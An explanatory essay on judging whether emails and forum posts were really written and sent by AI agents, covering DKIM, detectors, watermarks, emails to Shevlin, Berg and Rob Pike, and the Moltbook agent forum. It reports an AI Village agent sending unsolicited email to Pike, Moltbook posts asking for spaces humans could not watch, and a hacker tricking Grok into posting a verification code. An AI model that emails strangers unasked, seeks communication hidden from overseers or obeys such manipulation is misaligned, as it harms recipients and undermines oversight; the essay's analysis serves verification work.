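Every email has headers, lines of technical information that mail apps mostly hide. They include From, To, Subject and Date, as well as the "Received" lines, which trace the message's route. Each server that handles the message adds a Received line at the top, with the time and the numeric address of the machine that passed it on. A dishonest sender can forge the lowest Received lines before sending the message, but can't change the ones that the recipient's own server adds on arrival.

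The From line proves little by itself, because the sender's program fills it in and can put anything there. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is the standard that makes up for this. The sending server computes a hash of the body, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a word. It puts the hash in a new header, together with the name of the signing domain and a list of the other headers that the signature will cover. These must include From, and usually include the subject and date. The server then hashes the covered headers along with the new one, and signs the result with a private key that the domain keeps secret. With $H$ for the hash function, the body hash $b$ and the signature $s$ are

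$$b = H(\text{body}), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\big(H(\text{covered headers},\ \text{domain},\ b)\big)$$

The domain publishes the matching public key in DNS, the directory that computers use to look up domain names. The recipient's server fetches the key, recomputes both hashes from the message it received, and checks them against the signature. The check on $b$ fails if someone changed the body on the way, and the check on $s$ fails if they changed the subject line. In Gmail, "Show original" displays the headers and whether DKIM passed.

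The recipient never has the private key, so they can't have forged the signature. Web chats lack this protection because the user and the website hold the same keys. Anyone who gets the complete original email can repeat the check, as long as the domain still publishes the old public key or someone has kept a copy of it.

Few people pass on the complete original. Forwarding an email creates a new message that the forwarder's domain signs, and the forwarder can edit the old text inside it. A mailing list that adds a footer changes the body, so it no longer matches the signed hash. Screenshots and text copied into a post have no signature. A recipient who wants others to be able to check the signature should download the message as a file and share that. Redacting a private line in the file also breaks the signature, so a recipient who doesn't want to publish the whole message can let one trusted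 expert examine the file instead.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, published two emails in September 2026 that illustrate the difficulties with domains, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first sender claimed to be a Claude agent with a rented server and 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It had no domain, so it used a free service that gives any machine a name based on its numeric address. By its own account, six of its seven messages got through. Such a sender can't easily publish a DKIM key, because somebody else runs the domain. The second sender had its own domain, but said in a note that another provider had relayed the message because most mail services wouldn't accept mail from the sender's own server. If the relay signed the message, the signature would show only that the relay had sent it, so it's worth checking that the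 signing domain matches the address in the From line.

A valid signature shows that a domain sent the words in an email, and at a large service such as Gmail it also ties them to one account. It doesn't show whether a model or a person wrote them, or who asked for them. When a commenter suggested that Schneier's correspondents might be humans pretending to be agents, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI.

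### Whether a model wrote the words

People with practice can often tell from how a text reads whether a language model wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles, some by people and some by language models, to five people who often used such models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong about one of the articles. People who rarely used the models did little better than chance.

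AI-text detectors are programs that classify text as written by a person or by an AI. To train Pangram, a commercial detector, its makers take a text by a person, have a language model write another on the same subject at the same length, and train the detector to tell them apart. Jabarian and Imas, at the University of Chicago, tested Pangram and three other detectors in 2025 on about 2,000 human passages, including reviews, news and résumés, and on AI versions of them. Pangram's error rates were close to zero on both human and AI texts. It was the only one of the four that could wrongly flag 0.5% of human texts or fewer and still catch nearly all the AI ones. These figures are impressive, but they come from particular genres and from models that companies have since replaced. A letter that a person drafted and a chatbot polished may not fit clearly into either category.

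A detector also estimates only whether AI wrote an email, while most people want to know whether AI sent it. Suppose there are three explanations of an email: a person typed it, a person had a chatbot write it and pasted it in, or an agent wrote and sent it. Suppose also that their starting probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%, and that the detector flags 1% of human text and 98% of AI text. (These figures are invented, but the detection rates are in the range of the better detectors.) If the detector flags the email, the probability that a person typed it falls to about 0.3%, and the other two explanations rise to almost 50% each, so they remain equally likely. If the detector clears the email, the probability that a person typed it rises to about 93%. Detectors are therefore much better at identifying a person posing as an AI than at confirming that an AI acted alone.

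For the same reason, a positive result is most useful where the sender claims to be human. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a press inquiry from a "Michael Chen". The recipient found no record of a reporter by that name at the publication, and Pangram flagged the email as AI-generated. The site's source code also contained a system for contacting people and gathering quotes through automated written interviews. The code was better evidence than the Pangram result because it showed how a machine could have sent the email as well as written it.

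A text watermark can give a firmer answer than a detector, when there is one. In a well-known design from 2023, a secret key and the preceding words split the model's vocabulary at random into two halves, and the software tilts each draw slightly towards one half, the "green" tokens. Readers notice nothing. Someone with the key can count the green tokens. Ordinary text of $T$ tokens should contain about $T/2$ of them, so if a text contains $g$, the detector computes how many standard deviations that is above the expected number:

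$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, $z$ is about 4.2, and unmarked text would produce a count that high less than once in 50,000 tries. In a 40-token note, the same share (26 green tokens) would come up by chance about once in 25 tries. Rewording the text also weakens the signal. Google's watermark for Gemini is a more elaborate version of this. Anthropic doesn't appear to offer one for Claude, and the senders of all three emails below claimed to be Claude. Like a detector, a watermark can't show whether an AI sent an email, because AI text that a person pastes in carries the watermark too.

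### The email to Henry Shevlin

The email that reached Shevlin in late February 2026 had the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". Its sender had evidently read, or at least had a summary of, his recent paper *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*. Only in the second paragraph did the sender introduce itself as Claude Sonnet, "running as a stateful autonomous agent with persistent memory across sessions". ("Stateful" means that the software saves notes from one run and gives them to the model in the next.)

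Shevlin posted about the email on X, and for most of a month the public had little more than its wording to go on. Landymore wrote at the time, in *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him*, that nobody could be certain an AI had generated the email, and that a human might have prompted an agent to write it. A security blogger, in flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell’s Teapot to His Inbox*, accused Shevlin of publishing without examining the headers or asking Anthropic whether such a session existed. The post gave no source for this, and Shevlin may have looked at the headers without mentioning it.

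The blogger was right that the text of an email can't prove who wrote it, but overstated how well two other checks would work. The first was to look in the email's headers for traces of an agent's software, which differ from those left by a person typing into Gmail. But the agents of the AI Village, the project behind the email to Rob Pike below, type into Gmail and click its buttons as a person would, so this test would probably have labelled their mail as human. The second was to have Anthropic search its records for a session at the right time. Anthropic could do that for its own customers, but it would have good reasons not to discuss a customer with a stranger, and some operators use Claude through other companies' clouds.

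The operator eventually came forward on X. Fast Company Middle East identified him as Alexander Yue, a Stanford student of physics and computer science. Yue told the magazine that he had built the agent in 306 lines of code. It had web access, a lasting memory and limited credit, and his instructions left it to decide what to do and who to become. It read philosophy papers and then wrote to Shevlin, to a researcher at Anthropic and to another at Google DeepMind, but only Shevlin answered.

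The 306 lines are Yue's own count, and the magazine didn't report checking it. The count is plausible, because a program that sends text to a model, runs the commands in the reply and saves some notes can be very short. The model does the difficult part on someone else's computers. But the number is a poor guide to how much Yue steered the agent, since one line of code can hold a page of instructions.

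The New York Times published a second account in September, *Study A.I. Consciousness?*, which Infobae also published in Spanish as *¿Estudias la conciencia en la IA?* (2026). According to the article, Yue gave his agent a credit card and an email service, among other things, and told it that it was totally autonomous and should decide for itself what to do. Yue wondered whether that wording had pushed the agent towards thinking about its own existence, which matters for judging how far it chose its subject itself. The article describes the email as undoubtedly the work of an agent, but doesn't explain how the newspaper established this.

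There were straightforward ways to check this. Yue could have shown that he controlled the address by sending Shevlin a second message from it with a valid signature. The two researchers who never replied should have had emails from that address too. The agent's saved notes and command log would have shown it finding the paper and composing the letter. Fast Company's article mentions none of these checks and relies on what Yue and Shevlin told the magazine.

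Their story is still probably true. Shevlin had the original email and could have contradicted a stranger who falsely claimed it for attention, but he spoke to the same magazine and didn't dispute the story. Yue's account also made his agent seem less impressive, which someone inventing the story would be unlikely to do. The evidence doesn't show exactly what the agent did between Yue's instruction and the email.

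It is unclear why the correspondence ended. Yue told Fast Company that the agent couldn't read Shevlin's reply, perhaps because of an error. *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, says that the agent, which it calls Aris, ran out of its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. Fast Company is the better source because it spoke to Yue, who ran the agent, but the word "perhaps" suggests that he wasn't sure.

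Later retellings also made it unclear where Shevlin worked when he received the email. He was at Cambridge, and his job at Google DeepMind began in May, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* introduces him as a philosopher at Google DeepMind, so a reader might suspect that an AI company's employee was promoting AI.

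### The "Isabella Cognita" email

Cameron Berg runs Reciprocal Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI could be conscious. In October 2025, he published a paper on what language models report about themselves. Some months later, he got an email from an "Isabella Cognita". The sender claimed to be an agent running on Claude Opus 5 and offered its first-hand perspective on the questions he studied.

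The public evidence consists of a name, a claimed model and a couple of quoted sentences. None of the coverage identifies an operator, gives the sending domain or mentions a signature check. According to Infobae, Berg said that it wasn't clear whether the email had come from an AI and that a mischievous human could have written it.

Later articles dropped that caution. Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*, which cites the Times, describes the sender as an AI agent without qualification. Entrepreneur goes further and says that agents contacted researchers without prompting from humans, although the Times article it was retelling quotes Yue's instructions to his own AI.

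Entrepreneur also made a mistake that could have led a careful reader to the opposite error, concluding that the email was fake. Its summary dates the email to October, the month of the paper. Claude Opus 5 did not exist in October 2025, and even Opus 4.5 came out only that November. But the body of the same article, like the Times, dates the email to a few months after the paper, so the summary's date was wrong and the email may be real.

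The email seems somewhat more likely to have come from an agent than from a prankster, partly because it proposed a private exchange, while a prankster usually wants an audience. This argument is weak, because a prankster could have hoped that Berg would post the email, as Shevlin had posted his. By then, it was no longer rare for agents to write to people like Berg and Shevlin. Berg has had quite a few of these emails. Fast Company reported that other agents wrote to Shevlin after seeing his post, and according to Varsity, one of them asked to be put in touch with the first. But the publicity in March also gave pranksters a model to copy, and a prankster with a chatbot could produce a good imitation in a minute.

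The sender's motive matters more when the email asks for money. In the summer of 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord got an email from a self-described agent asking him to help fund its continued existence, and he worried that it was a scam. Criminals have a much more obvious reason to write that email than the one Berg received.

Berg could learn more from the headers in his own copy of the email, which would give the domain and possibly lead to an operator who could produce logs. He could also reply at odd hours and see how quickly long, detailed answers arrive, since a person using a chatbot to write them would sometimes be asleep. Slow replies would prove little, because some agents run only at set times.

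### The thank-you note to Rob Pike

Rob Pike is a programmer who helped create the Go language and UTF-8, the standard way of storing text on computers. On Christmas Day 2025, he received an email from a sender named "Claude Opus 4.5" thanking him for decades of work. Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky, along with furious abuse of the people responsible.

The software developer Simon Willison investigated, and explains in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) that the address was on the domain of the AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage. Since April, Sage had been giving a group of agents computers, a group chat and a series of goals, and letting the public replay what they did. The goal for Christmas Day was "Do random acts of kindness."

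Willison couldn't easily find Pike in the replay. However, his browser's developer tools showed that the page was loading what looked like complete transcripts in the background, so he saved everything it loaded and searched the files. He then had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, pull out the relevant entries in order. The times are in UTC:

| Time | What the agent logged |
|---|---|
| 18:37 | It had found Pike's email address in the public record of a change to Go's code, and typed it into a new message |
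| 18:39 | It had typed the subject line, but the session ended before it wrote the body |
| 18:42 | It had typed six paragraphs, and had not yet pressed "send" |
| 18:43 | It had sent the email, and the count in the "sent" folder had gone from 58 to 59 |

The subject line in the log matches the one in Pike's screenshot word for word. The sending times also match. The agent noted that Gmail showed the email as sent at 10:43 a.m. in California, and the screenshot shows 5:43 a.m. in Sydney, both of which are 18:43 UTC. The email to Pike was the agent's third that day, after emails to the creators of two other programming languages, and the agent was already considering whom to thank next.

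Adam Binksmith, who co-created the AI Village, responded to Willison's post without disputing any of this. He said that the team had instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails and should have done so sooner. Gizmodo's *Legendary dev loses his mind over AI agent's unsolicited act of kindness* gives the same explanation of the email, but it refers to Willison's post and so adds little independent support.

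This case has by far the strongest evidence of the three, because the two main records came from people with no reason to help each other. Pike had the email and was angry with whoever sent it. Sage had the log, and had been publishing such logs for months before anyone complained. To fake the case, Sage would have had to insert a false trail into the log, including three sessions that ended too early, and then accept the blame. For Shevlin's email, the public has the recipient's copy and an operator's description of what his agent did, while for Berg's it has only the recipient's side.

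The log also contained the agent's instruction, which nobody could have recovered by checking the email. The organisers had asked for kindness, and in the entries that Willison published, the agent itself turned that request into an email to Pike. Without the log, people could have kept arguing about whether somebody at Sage had chosen him.

The domain also cleared up confusion about who was responsible. Because the sender had the same name as Anthropic's model, some commenters Willison saw were outraged that Anthropic would send such emails. Anthropic had made the model but had no part in running the project.

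The evidence has weak spots. Sage controls the log and could have altered it. The entries Willison quotes are also the agent's own descriptions of what it had done, which aren't always right. For example, the agent called Christmas "Day 268", but the replay page Willison used for that date was for Day 265. Pike's copy of the email independently confirms that it was sent, which is the most important step. Nobody seems to have published a DKIM check of that copy, but Binksmith's reply made one largely unnecessary.

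## Posts on sites built for AI agents

The thank-you note Rob Pike received was easy to trace because Sage published its agents' logs. On a public website where thousands of strangers' agents post, readers usually have no logs. The best-known such site is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that humans could read but that reserved posting for AI agents. Matt Schlicht, the chief executive of Octane AI, opened it in late January 2026.

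Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and asking for places to talk where no human could listen. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the activity "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Others soon set out to debunk the screenshots, and some were as careless as the people who had shared them.

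Anyone can check whether a public post is on the site, but finding it there shows only that a person or a program posted it from an account with a particular name.

### How agents joined and posted

Moltbook's agents mostly ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an assistant on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joined. The agent read an instruction file from Moltbook and registered by sending the site a single request, with no proof of identity. The owner then confirmed the agent by email and by posting on X. Each agent sent its API key, a long string that works as a password for programs, with every post.

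The instruction file also included a step for adding Moltbook to the agent's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals. Each time it woke, the agent downloaded a checklist from Moltbook and worked through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. An agent could therefore keep posting for weeks without its owner doing anything.

An agent could also post exactly what its owner wanted. Moltbook's server received a key and some text, and the owner could supply both. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tested the site's security, told Field (2026) in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that the human share of posts was "close to impossible to measure" because nobody knows what produced a post before it reached the site. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* mentions a Wired reporter who posed as a bot fairly easily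 with help from ChatGPT.

The confirmation on X tied a Moltbook account to an X account, but it did not show that an AI controlled the Moltbook account. O'Reilly demonstrated this with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers people on X. He tricked Grok into posting the verification code for an account he had named Grok-1, and Moltbook then displayed his account as verified.

In late February, Moltbook began requiring agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became visible. The puzzle may stop someone who types posts by hand, but a person with a chatbot can get past it. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% in the following week, though Moltbook had loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time.

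### The open database

For the site's first few days, strangers could post as an agent too. Schlicht had said publicly that he had AI write all of Moltbook's code. The security company Wiz looked at the site as an ordinary visitor would, and within minutes found a key to its database in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser. Sending browsers a key is normal for this type of database as long as the site's owner sets rules about what each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook had set none.

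Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that this exposed 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private conversations between agents, and the API keys of every registered agent. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent. Wiz also found that it could edit existing posts, and confirmed this by changing one. O'Reilly had found the same fault independently, and 404 Media reported that it let anyone take control of the agents and post whatever they liked.

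A mail server's signature is good evidence of a message's origin because the domain keeps its private key secret. Anyone could get Moltbook's keys until 23:29 UTC on January 31, and could edit its posts for about another hour. Many of the most famous posts are older than that, so even their account names are weak evidence of where they came from. However, Wiz doesn't name any famous post that an intruder forged or altered. An agent's owner could also dictate its posts without using the flaw, so forgery by strangers is possible but not necessarily the most likely explanation.

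The database also listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised, or 88 agents per owner. This average doesn't establish Wiz's conclusion that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots", because it would be the same if one person had registered almost all the agents with a script and every other owner had just one. Moltbook had no limit on registrations, and *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that a large fraction of the 1.5 million accounts may share a single network origin.

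Most of those accounts also never posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found about 121,000 agents that posted between January 27 and March 9, which is 8% of the 1.5 million accounts. In their data, almost every X account linked to an agent was linked to only one. They concluded that there were no bot farms, but the evidence doesn't support that, because one person with fifty throwaway X accounts would look like fifty owners. The typical linked X account had no followers, and 71% had neither a picture nor a description.

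The 88-to-1 ratio is good evidence that Moltbook's membership figure was inflated. It is little evidence of who wrote the posts, since people can dictate everything their agents post or give them no direction at all, however many they own.

### Three viral screenshots

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, tried to trace the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He reported in a post on X, quoted by 9to5Mac, that two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that didn't exist.

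For the first two posts, Stewart had established who owned the agents and that the owners stood to gain, but not who wrote the words. An owner with an app to sell might have typed the post or told the agent to promote the app. The agent might also have brought up the app unprompted because it was helping to build it and had notes about it in its files. The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar link in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026). An agent called Eudaemon_0 had been campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents, and it favoured an app its own user had made. Alexander read this as excessive loyalty, perhaps with some direct control by the user. In any of these cases, the post is poor evidence that agents want to hide from people.

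The third finding depends on a search that didn't find the post. Someone may have deleted it, and Reason (2026) reported only that it "may have never existed". Moltbook was also so overloaded at the time that Alexander gave up browsing it. A better test is to search the copies of posts that researchers saved. Brach and colleagues have published 232,000 posts from the first 12 days, and other groups have their own collections. If none of these contains the words in a screenshot, the screenshot is much more likely to be forged, though a post deleted within minutes could be missing from all of them.

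Stewart opened his post on X by warning that a lot of the Moltbook material was fake. His three cases were the most viral ones on a single, alarming subject, where fakes are likely to be most common, so they are weak evidence about the rest of the site. He was more measured later, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and AI writing on topics chosen by humans.

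In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander describes trying to reproduce the behaviour on a small scale. He asked his own agent, a copy of Claude, to take part, and it wrote comments much like everyone else's. A model can therefore write in this style without someone dictating the text. Alexander also points out that comments were arriving too fast for humans to have typed them all. But he notes that any particularly interesting post might still have started with a human.

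### Reading direction from the clock

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, tried to use the timing of agents' posts to separate directed agents from undirected ones across the whole of Moltbook. The February 12 version of *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) analyses 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks.

At first, Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site no more than once every four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who told it to post at once would break the rhythm. To measure the rhythm, he took the gaps between an agent's posts and computed their coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation $s$ divided by their mean $\bar g$:

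$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar g}$$

Four gaps of 4 hours between posts have a coefficient of variation of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a coefficient of about 1.3. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous, agents above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous. He left out comments because an agent may comment in reaction to something rather than on schedule.

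He scored only agents with at least five posts, which left 9,838 of the 55,932. He classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

Li then looked for the origins of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each, he searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords and checked its author's timing score. He also compared how common the theme was before the site went offline for a security fix and after it came back. He classed a theme as probably seeded by humans if its first author scored above 1.0 or if its share of content fell by more than half, except where the theme matched Moltbook's own suggestions.

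| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | No score | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
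| Secret languages | No score | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li reported that no viral phenomenon came from a clearly autonomous agent. The table is consistent with this, but only four of the six first authors had a timing score. Since 15.3% of all scored agents were classed as autonomous, a random sample of four would contain no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The finding would therefore be unsurprising even if human direction were unrelated to which themes went viral.

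The first use of a keyword is also a poor guide to where an idea came from. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Later agents could have written about consciousness without reading that post, since language models readily take up the subject. Li thought the post's sophistication suggested that a human had written it carefully, but models easily write posts like it.

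The drops in some subjects' share of posts are ambiguous too. Li took the decline in hostility to humans as compelling evidence that humans had been behind the hostility, but he attributed the decline in talk of "my human" to the outage, which had disrupted the site's automated suggestions. Part of both declines could have a simpler explanation, because promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total after the restart and left a smaller share for most other subjects.

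### What else makes an agent irregular

The timing scores have a more basic problem, because an agent that nobody is directing can easily get a high one. By Li's own description, an agent decides at each wake-up whether to post. Suppose it does so with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance that the next post comes exactly $k$ wake-ups later is $(1-p)^{k-1}p$. The gaps then have a mean of $1/p$ wake-ups and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, so

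$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}\,/\,p}{1/p} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts at a quarter of its wake-ups scores 0.87, which Li would call ambiguous. The method can identify an undirected agent only if the agent scores below 0.5, which requires it to post at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups.

The outage can push the long-run score above 1.0, although skipped wake-ups can't. For example, an agent that posts every four hours whenever the site is online could have a record of ten 4-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap from the outage. The mean gap is 7.6 hours and the standard deviation is 11.5 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.5, which puts a perfectly regular agent well inside the human-influenced group. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than one second but doesn't describe any step that removes the outage.

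A change in the instructions has a similar effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the interval between wake-ups dropped from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. An agent that posted at every wake-up for five days under the old rule and five days under the new one would have 30 long gaps and 240 short ones. Its coefficient of variation would be 1.24, even though it followed the site's instructions throughout.

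Neither problem affects agents that first posted after February 5. Li found that newcomers raised the autonomous share by 4.6 percentage points, which fits the idea that the outage and the rule change had made older agents look irregular. (Newcomers also had shorter records, which contain fewer interruptions of any kind.)

Missing data would also distort the scores. Li called his collection of posts complete, but Brach and colleagues list another with 760,000 posts, more than three times as many, from almost the same two weeks. If Li's collection included a random 30% of posts, an agent that posted at every wake-up would seem to post at only 30% of them and would score 0.84 by the formula above. The two collections may have counted posts differently, so Li's could be missing far fewer than 70% of posts.

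A low score isn't good evidence of autonomy either. An owner can tell an agent to advertise an app every time it wakes, and the advertisements will appear at regular intervals. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time can post only six times a day. Many of the "autonomous" agents must have been following some other schedule, such as the new 30-minute one or one set by a simple script.

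### The outage as a test

Li acknowledged that he had no examples of agents known to have been directed or left alone, so he looked for other ways to check the scores. In the February 7 version, which covered fewer days and required only three posts per agent, he reported that suspicious content and throwaway owner accounts were more common among irregular agents, and he presented this as validation. These links disappeared in the final version, and Li called their absence informative because, he said, it showed that timing and content captured different things. A check gives a method little support if either result would have counted in its favour. The human-influenced share also rose from 36.8% to 54.8% between the two versions.

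That left the outage as the main test. Li wrote that Moltbook had reset every agent's credentials when it came back, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this to mean that human-operated agents had returned first, as one would expect if their owners were paying attention.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% comes from the earlier version, and the figure in the final version is 54.8%. The test is also partly circular, because an agent that posted before the outage and again soon after the restart has a very long gap in its record, which tends to make it irregular under Li's method. Agents that returned early would therefore score high on irregularity even if their owners had only reconnected them.

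Elsewhere in the same version, Li gave the opposite account. He reported that the autonomous share peaked at 47.9% from February 3 to 6, and explained that scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration and had resumed before human operators came back. Directed agents could have dominated the first six hours and scheduled ones the next three days, but the two explanations can't both be right, because they disagree about whether scheduled agents needed their owners to reconnect them.

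Even the dates of Moltbook's shutdown are uncertain. Li put the shutdown at 17:35 UTC on January 31 and the restart at 13:25 on February 3. Those times are about 68 hours apart, but he consistently described the outage as lasting 44. If the shutdown was a day later, the outage lasted 43 hours and 50 minutes, so "January 31" is probably a slip for February 1, the date Li gave in his introduction. Wiz's timeline supports this, since Wiz first contacted Moltbook four hours after Li's stated shutdown and could still edit posts after midnight. But Li also used the January time to divide posts into "before" and "after" groups, so the slip would have left a day of ordinary activity out of the "before" group.

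A shutdown on February 1 doesn't fit all the evidence either. Li's own data include 101 comments from four very active accounts on February 2, when the site should have been offline all day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a spike in activity around February 1 and 2. Perhaps the site was only partly down. Li wrote that he produced the study in under three weeks with extensive use of AI tools, and that errors might remain.

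The evidence about those four accounts is much stronger than the timing scores, because irregular timing has many ordinary causes. Together the accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected up to February 5, nearly all of them on that day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Agents acting independently would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so somebody was probably running the four accounts together.

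A better version of Li's test would check whether the gaps between posts fall near multiples of the wake-up interval. An undirected agent on a four-hour cycle might post after 4, 8 or 12 hours, but seldom after 5.5, whereas an owner could prompt it to post at any time. Researchers could run their own agents, prompt only some of them, and see how often the test correctly identified which had been prompted. Li recommended controlled experiments of this kind.

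### What later studies found

Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same coefficient to the 100 most active agents that were still posting in early March, this time including comments. They classed 99 of the agents as irregular and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Li's. One agent had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No human types that fast, so they read the pattern as a sign of automated programs that work in bursts and then go quiet. A human may still have written the program and chosen its message. Irregular timing can come from an owner's interruptions or from software running unattended, and the coefficient can't distinguish the two.

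Their comparison of instruction files also suggests that Moltbook itself, and not only the owner or the agent, directs what agents do. On February 8, Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Agents mostly ignored gentle advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. Li had also traced the phrase "my human" to the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Someone checking a Moltbook post should therefore look up the site's instructions from the date of the post, which is often possible because the Wayback Machine saved 41 copies of the files.

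(Some effects were smaller than they sound. After Moltbook banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main forum, such posts fell there by 83%. But posting as a whole fell too, and cryptocurrency's share of the forum only went from 40.5% to 35.7%.)

Brach and colleagues cite another study that found activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Brach and colleagues take this as a sign that owners often triggered the posts. That is plausible, but OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, and many people switch their computers off at night. Owners also tend to set up new agents while awake, and before the February limits a new agent was busiest on its first day. Both patterns would produce a daytime peak even if nobody chose what the agents wrote.

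Researchers disagree about whether to assume that every account on these sites is an AI agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook as a network where every participant is one. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful. The most prolific account in its data posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation, but the researchers state that they did not check whether all the accounts were non-human. Their findings therefore apply to text that looks like an agent's, whoever wrote it.

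### Debunkings that went too far

The post that Karpathy shared called for private spaces where humans couldn't watch. On February 8, Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) quoted MIT Technology Review as stating flatly that the post was fake, written by a human pretending to be a bot. In March, Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quoted a more cautious passage from the magazine, which concerns viral comments in general and attributes the claim that people had posed as bots to "many people". Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* called the screenshots themselves fake, which could mean that the posts never existed.

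Each of these claims needs different evidence. The post appears to be one of Eudaemon_0's. If so, the best public evidence against it is that the agent's owner had made a messaging app. That is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that he typed the post.

The claim grew as it spread. Business Today reported in its headline that the site's viral posts, in the plural, were written by humans. An AI-generated summary on NDTV's *Posts On Moltbook, A Social Network For Bots* went further, stating that Moltbook had "mostly human posts". It also gave the site's launch date as January 2024, two years too early.

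Other critics confused setting up an agent with directing it. In Schneier's excerpt, an AI developer claims that "nothing happens without explicit human direction" on Moltbook. ArtReview claimed Wiz's security findings confirmed that everything on the site had been prompted. But Wiz had found exposed keys and counted owners without seeing the owners' instructions, and the heartbeat existed so that agents could post without a new request.

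Li's results are also easy to overstate. Complex reported that he had found many humans writing in character as their agents, but he had measured irregular timing. The 54.8% figure is the share of scored agents with irregular timing, and those agents make up less than 10% of all the agents in the study. It is not the share of posts, or of activity, that came from humans posing as bots. An agent's timing can also be irregular when its owner has only asked it to post something, or has done nothing.

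A person's claim to have written an agent's viral post also needs checking, since they may be joking or taking credit for someone else's work. Being able to log in to the agent's account would normally be good evidence, but it is weaker if strangers have had access to the keys to every account. A reliably dated draft from before the post appeared would be more convincing, as would a record showing that the agent had been linked to that person's X account from the start.

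## How much the operator directed the behaviour

Operators usually give an agent some direction without writing every word it posts. The organisers of the AI Village asked for acts of kindness, and their agent chose to thank Rob Pike. Yue told his agent to decide for itself what to do, and it wrote to a philosopher. In both cases a person gave the instructions and the model chose the specific act, so it is more useful to ask what the person contributed, and which records would show it, than to ask whether "the human or the AI" did it.

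### Degrees of involvement

The table runs from the most human involvement to the least.

| What the person did | Trace it tends to leave | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the text and posted it under the agent's name | Writing unlike the agent's other posts; activity that stops when a person would sleep | Model logs, which would not contain the text |
| Ordered the act | Often nothing in public, because the agent still does the writing and posting | All messages between operator and agent |
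| Approved a draft | Perhaps a delay between writing and publishing | The same messages, and the saved draft |
| Gave the agent a personality | The same attitudes and phrases in posts on unrelated subjects | Dated version history of the configuration files |
| Set a broad goal | A run of similar acts, most of them dull | The full instructions, including the text of scheduled tasks |
| Set only a schedule | Regular activity on subjects that wander | The schedule, and everything the model received when it woke |

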